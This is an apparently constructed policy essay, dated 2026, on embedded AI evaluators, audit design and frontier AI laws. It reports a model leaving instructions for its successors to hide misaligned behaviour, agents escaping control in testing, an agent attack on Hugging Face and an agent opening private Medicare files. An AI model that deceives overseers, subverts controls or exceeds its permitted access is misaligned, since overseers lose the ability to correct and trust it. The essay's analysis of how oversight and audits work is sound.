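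McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be most useful if it gave the estimates from the private August report alongside the public wording, and showed how each estimate had changed since. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get METR's full report.

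## From voluntary pledges to audit contracts

METR could measure Anthropic's pace only because the company agreed to it, and the company was able to drop one planned check halfway through. Between 12 September and 16 November 2026, developers promised outsiders more reliable terms. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Six companies signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed detailed terms with particular evaluators. These commitments differ a lot in how close they come to an audit.

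### Seven tests

An evaluator can learn a great deal from a company that wants to cooperate, but an audit also has to work when the company doesn't want it to. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a company's monitors miss one in five of the sessions in which AI agents use tools. The company has at least seven ways to keep that suspicion from being confirmed or acted on, and an audit needs a rule against each.

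- The company could reply that 80% coverage is good. An audit needs stated criteria, which someone set before the work began.
- It could point out that the agreement covers only its flagship model, while the unmonitored sessions involve another. The auditor needs a scope that the company cannot narrow alone.
- It could decline to hand over the session logs. The auditor needs rights to evidence, and someone other than the company to settle disputes about them.
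- It could remind the evaluator that it will soon be choosing next year's evaluators. Somebody else should choose and pay the assessor.
- It could cut the finding from the report, so the auditor needs freedom to publish everything except real secrets.
- It could send the report only to the managers who run the monitors. An audit needs a recipient with the authority to order changes.
- It could accept the finding and carry on as before, unless failure has consequences.

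Evaluators can do useful work without passing most of these tests. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report would fail most of them, yet Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised. The tests matter when a company has something to hide, or when honest managers have persuaded themselves that a problem is minor.

### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

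Taken literally, that is a lot of access. An employee can search internal documents, ask someone on another team what happened, and come across things that nobody thought to show them. But a safety researcher and a salesperson have very different permissions, so the phrase means little until the company says which employee it means. Employees also can't usually publish what they find, and their employer can dismiss them, so even a generous reading of the phrase covers only access to evidence.

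On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review sets out its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check again. A committee of independent directors should oversee both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

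This structure is sensible, but the external auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed its monitors to check one session in ten, and they did, the controls would pass even though nobody checked the other 90%.

The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent, which methods an auditor should use, whether anyone outside the company will see the report, or what the directors must do about a serious problem. It has no legal force and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text acknowledges that lawmakers might one day turn the four layers into law.

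### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. A day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

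Six METR staff now have desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

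Anthropic excludes architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. It says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Leaks are a real risk, but architecture can matter a great deal for safety. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would be of little use if Anthropic moved to a design that did most of its reasoning without writing it down. METR would want to know about such a move early, but under these terms Anthropic decides whether to disclose it.

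The terms on publication are better. Anthropic has no veto over what METR writes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Redactions hid most of the best evidence in METR's November report, and how much the new terms improve on that depends on how the categories are worded. Anthropic regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and METR needed that information to judge why development had sped up.

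METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It therefore can't publish its view of the weapons claims as freely as METR can publish its view of the alignment claims. Some findings about weapons would be dangerous to publish, but redactions like those in the middle tier could remove them without giving Anthropic control over the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

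### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the parties' descriptions at length.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get around the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI had already seen something like this. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions that invited its future versions to hide mistakes and misaligned behaviour from users. Apollo will assess four claims:

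1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. No model has attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

These are unusually good claims to audit because evidence could disprove each one. A single log of an attempt would refute the third. But Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that models attempted subversion in three weeks of a year and Apollo examined eight weeks chosen at random. The probability that it would miss all three is 44/52 × 43/51 × 42/50, or about 60%. If OpenAI knew which weeks were bad, it could steer Apollo away from all of them, and Apollo would truthfully report that it had found nothing.

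Apollo can examine relevant training code and data, reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has promised Apollo not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists those reasons but omits the promise. The promise helps, though a company that wanted to break it could usually cite security as its reason for withholding information.

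Apollo will publish two reports, one on incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. The same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on staff interviews are stricter. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team with confidential information relevant to the work, Apollo must go through OpenAI before continuing the conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing would need to use another channel.

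Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation and, if OpenAI declines, can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it is fair only to the extent that Apollo can access the logs, since employees are most useful as sources when no document records what happened.

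METR's agreement gives it more freedom but a narrower scope. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

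Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The 2027 study seems especially valuable, because even a perfect test is useless if managers ignore the result. Goodfire's work is less like an audit. It will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

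### Four texts, seven tests

| Test | September pledges | White House Accord | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | None agreed yet | Controls operate as the company intends | No fixed criteria; METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Four claims for Apollo; set topics for the others |
| Scope the company can't narrow alone | None agreed yet | No | Broad, outside three excluded categories | No; METR sets priorities within one training run |
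| Rights to evidence | "Employee-like access", undefined | None specified | Similar to the company's risk staff | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI can withhold some |
| Independent choice and pay | None agreed yet | Company picks its auditor; no rule on pay | Anthropic picks; evaluators must not depend on it financially | OpenAI picks all four and pays two |
| Freedom to publish | None agreed yet | No duty or right to publish | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR can criticise | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |
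| Recipient with authority | None | Committee of the company's directors | The public, which has no authority | Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Consequences for failure | Embarrassment | No penalties | Embarrassment | Embarrassment |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on evidence and publication. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is better on criteria, since readers will be able to see whether each of the four claims withstood the assessment. OpenAI also gives its board's Safety and Security Committee the full reports and lets the committee speak directly to the assessors. This access is useful if managers have misled the board, but less useful if the board shares their commercial interests.

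None of the texts gives anyone outside the company the power to order it to change anything.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Many researchers saw the November agreements as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo objected to one of its own conditions, arguing that evaluators should be able to share results with a suitable outside audience even when the developer tries to prevent it.

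OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which had promised more.

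Ahmad's description and the criticism can both be accurate. An assessor with the training code for one model has deep access, but an employee also has broad access, which lets people find problems nobody told them to look for. I think Mowshowitz is right to welcome the agreements and still conclude that they don't fulfil the pledge.

The dispute became more bitter when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. TecnoAndroid reports that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with METR.

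Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give the company's safety committees a different account of each case. Korbak had tried to follow the policies on outside contacts, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press leak about new model architectures.

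Outsiders have a detailed account from one side and only a brief accusation from the other, so they can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Companies must be able to dismiss people who leak their secrets. But staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators will probably be more guarded with future evaluators, whoever was right, so interviews will be less useful even if the contract allows them.

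The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company's November list of authorised staff makes the limits clearer, but it does so by forbidding most conversations unless OpenAI approves them. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to METR about anything outside the excluded categories. A nervous employee would find Anthropic's rule much easier to use, because they wouldn't have to ask a manager for permission to discuss a problem the manager may have caused.

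### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI will pay Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce will take no fee from OpenAI, though they may accept computing or API credits. METR has accepted credits for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early METR statement that companies had provided credits and some non-public access, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

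METR instead relies on donations, so it doesn't need developers' business, but it still needs them to give it access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they tread carefully so that companies will admit them again. Refusing fees reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, so a regulator should ask whether an evaluator's main donors own shares in the companies it assesses.

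Commercial evaluators can have more at stake. Goodfire sells the tools it will use to analyse OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. A regulator would need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic before relying on Faculty's findings.

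People move between these organisations too. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Anthropic had offered a job to one of the METR staff who assessed it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic requires its embedded evaluators to hold no shares in the company. METR's embedded staff also work separately, so that even METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

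The teams are tiny compared with the companies. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces, and to leave something important unread. He would rather have the arrangement than not, but calls it a pilot.

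How serious this is depends on what the team has to establish. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, they will provide 24 person-months, or six for each claim. That is nearly four times the effort METR put into measuring acceleration at Anthropic, and far more than the six days METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. It may be enough to check four narrow claims about chosen models, but not to vouch for the whole company. Hiring more people will help only if evaluators can find them, and developers are competing for the same researchers.

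### What happened when companies stopped choosing

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the trial to new rules.

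Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated about a fifth of the readings, chosen at random, as back-checks. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference held when the researchers compared each auditor's own reports, so the new rules didn't work only by bringing in more honest auditors.

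Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the cuts came mostly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment in its audit scheme.

This is strong evidence that a client's power over an auditor can corrupt a whole market, but several features of the trial don't carry over to AI. A technician can measure what a plant's chimney emits and compare it with a legal limit, and a second technician can repeat the reading soon afterwards. Evaluators can do something similar with a capability test or a search for jailbreaks, but not with a judgement that a model's training gave it no incentive to subvert controls, because two honest teams might disagree about that.

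Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, whereas a lottery among METR, Apollo and Transluce would sometimes assign a team to work that another could do better. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules, so an honest reading had consequences. If nobody can act on an AI audit, better reports might inform outsiders without changing what the company does.

The researchers introduced most of their changes together, so the trial can't cleanly separate their effects. I suspect back-checks are the part AI evaluators could copy soonest. If a second team repeated a random 20% of an evaluator's tests and noticed every false result among them, an evaluator who had falsified ten results would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. Back-checks would also catch honest mistakes, such as a badly configured harness. Such mistakes may be a bigger problem than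 dishonesty, because many evaluators in the field care more about safety than about fees.

A central funding pool also looks feasible. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay into one, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if each company still chooses its own evaluator, the pool would change only who pays.

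### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. A large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, and the examiners are there to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

The main difference is whom the examiners work for. Bank examiners represent a regulator, and the bank can neither choose them nor end their visit. The law gives them a right to the bank's records, and the regulator can order the bank to change. In exchange, they usually keep what they find confidential. METR's position at Anthropic is nearly the opposite, since it can tell the public a great deal but can't order anything. It has to rely on publication where a bank regulator can rely on its authority, so redactions weaken oversight more at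 an AI company than they would at a bank.

Resident examiners can miss things too. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The *New York Times* reported that year that around 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none were assigned to that office. Six examiners at an AI company could much more easily leave a risky area unchecked. Even a better-staffed team would need a complete list of the company's models and the freedom to inspect wherever it expects problems.

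Financial auditing is a weak argument for leaving AI evaluators as they are. Companies choose and pay their auditors, but many other rules limit the damage. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditors of listed American companies. It banned auditors from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, required the lead partner to rotate off after five years, and created a board to inspect the audit firms. Auditors also judge the accounts against detailed standards that their clients didn't write.

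Bond-rating agencies had fewer of those protections before 2008. Issuers paid the agencies and could shop around for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh fears that AI audits will repeat this pattern. OpenAI's four agreements aren't ratings shopping, since the assessors examine different subjects and two of them work unpaid. Still, a developer that negotiates separately with each evaluator can find out who accepts the weakest terms. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of common standards, under which evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The letter also suggested that each company admit several groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff.

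### The case for staying voluntary

A big advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. METR's staff were at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Few legislatures could define the role of embedded evaluator in that time, let alone place someone in it.

Voluntary work has also taught evaluators what to ask for. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about their use of AI and the pace of progress. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one new product, and designed the exercise to be repeatable. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. They probably would not have been so open in a first attempt if every finding could have led to a fine.

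A rule written too early could also lock in the wrong practice. OpenAI is right that there is no established standard for embedded evaluations, and the best terms may differ from those either company has tried. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessors complement a company's own safety processes but can't replace them, because the company's staff know the systems better.

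These are good reasons to let companies and evaluators experiment, but weaker reasons to let a company decide whether the experiment continues after it has seen a problem. A voluntary arrangement is least dependable when a finding would delay a valuable model and a rival is close behind. Companies with the worst records also have the least reason to volunteer. Bauer-Kahan worries that some testing will be a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy's concern about minimal compliance doesn't really rebut this, since a company that would do the minimum under a law might do nothing without one.

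The weeks between September and November also show how quickly a company can narrow a promise that only it interprets. Altman promised employee-like access, but nine weeks later OpenAI offered access limited to models, periods and staff of its choosing. It may have had good reasons for every restriction, but no one outside the company could require it to keep the original promise or explain the change.

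Developers could fix part of this now by putting the promise into a contract. They could agree to a fixed term, leave disputes over scope and evidence to an outside arbitrator, and let the evaluator announce any attempt to end the work early. A company could still experiment with different kinds of assessment, but it would give up the right to cancel one because of what the evaluators were finding.

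## What the law lets regulators demand

A statute can give a regulator rights similar to those an evaluator gets by contract, but without the developer's consent. By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI. The EU's powers to collect evidence are by far the strongest, but they are clearest for models on the market and weaker for those a company uses only internally.

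### The European Union

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office. Developers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent requests for information that month.

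Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. If the answers aren't enough, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

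Developers must document a model's training compute, training time and test results, but not the number of researchers or the share of research that AI does. The Commission could still ask for these figures if it linked them to the duty to assess systemic risks. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that its pace is unrelated to risk, since it said in a November stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold for AI research.

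Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also promise a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The AI Office could later compare this forecast of the company's own pace with what happened.

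The Act's reach over unreleased models is less certain. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's introductory notes also exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for a model that only speeds up its research, though the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. The Commission should still learn that a large model exists, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the compute threshold.

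### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A well-funded company that trained a frontier model but sold nothing would be exempt from most of them. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

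Large developers must publish a safety framework and, before they release a new or substantially modified model, a transparency report. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the state's main regular source of information about unreleased models. The statute, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires them every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. The office has no right to the logs, permissions or test results behind a summary, and it can't demand access to a model.

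The companies also write most of the criteria. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

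SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to a statement like the one in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled its pace, but in the private version it called a doubling plausible. The attorney general would need to see the private version to tell whether he had a case.

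In the Carnegie Endowment's November report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but conclude that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect early choices, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, to shape oversight for years. The group has close ties to the people it advises and writes about. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

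California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which rest on older, more general laws. Bonta had served OpenAI an investigative subpoena in September. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

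OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are accurate, the state obtained a total but no account of what happened each time. A court could order OpenAI to produce the records, but that might take months or years, so a regulator that has to sue for them will usually get them too late to affect a release.

### What California has added

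Two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September prepare for outside audits but don't require frontier developers to undergo them. SB 813 sets up a process for recognising "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting AI audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026).

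Newsom then asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. One proposal, listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, would make frontier developers embed a verification organisation in their labs. The group's recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and that it could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

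CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Neither account mentions a recommendation to embed evaluators. Independent testing during training would give outsiders some of the early access an embedded evaluator would have, but not the daily contact with staff.

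The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature enacts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could adjust some details without a new statute.

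Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they must help pay for the office. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership, so the office would learn who was building a model but almost nothing about what the model could do. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law has neither.

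Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The bill also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping, reporting and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

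The audits have much the same weakness as those in the White House Accord, since a company chooses its own auditor and writes much of the framework that the auditor checks. A legal duty is still an improvement, because the company can't cancel the audit if it starts to go badly.

The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028.

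### Washington and London

The United States government briefly had more insight into unreleased models than any state has now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on large training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with developers and has no general power to require testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte supports the bill and that the Democrat Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote.

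Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement. Developers have given it considerable access, but it can't compel them to hand over a model, extend a test that was too short, or disclose that they already use a more capable model internally. Other British regulators can demand information about data protection, online safety or competition, but none has a general duty to check claims about catastrophic AI risk.

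The table sets out these powers, with the "large developer" duties for the three states.

| Regime | Who must provide information | What officials can see, and when | Maximum penalty | Unreleased models | Data on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of general-purpose models, with more from the largest | Documents on request; the model itself for an evaluation; signatories' reports by release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Notice of large models; internal use uncertain | Training compute; signatories' forecasts of their next risk tier |
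| California | Companies above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Internal-use summaries, usually every three months; serious incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Summaries only | None required |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same companies | Disclosure statement before development; serious incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Summaries and the disclosure statement | None required |
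| Illinois, from 2027 | Much the same companies | Internal-use summaries; serious incidents in 72 hours; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Summaries, and possibly audit findings | None required |
| US and UK testing bodies | Companies that agree | Whatever the agreement allows | None | By agreement | By agreement |

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this one to three months later, in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out, depending on when in August that was.

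The table applies several reporting deadlines to the earliest and latest days on which OpenAI could have learned of the incident.

| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If it learned on 31 August | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not, without death, injury or a catastrophe |
| EU Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | Unclear for an incident in Australia |
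| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, since neither law was in force |
| California experts' proposal: 48 hours | 3 August | 2 September | No, since it is only a proposal |

Even if California's deadline had applied, it would have produced an earlier report only if OpenAI had learned of the incident before 26 August. The definition of a reportable incident is a bigger obstacle. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a high bar. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer can also count, only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly reads government files might meet none of these conditions.

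Reporting deadlines also depend on when they start running. California's runs from the day the developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers. Under the New York governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that took three weeks to determine this could still report on time. A better rule would start the deadline at the first credible sign of unauthorised access and let the company correct its report later.

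A duty to monitor agents might have shortened the months before OpenAI noticed the Medicare access, which no reporting deadline would have done. NPR reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A duty to search past records for similar incidents would also have helped. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If the law had given it two weeks from then to search, and it had found the Medicare access, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 August, 34 days earlier than the report came.

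Such a search works only if the company still has the logs. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what they must investigate afterwards or which evidence they must keep.

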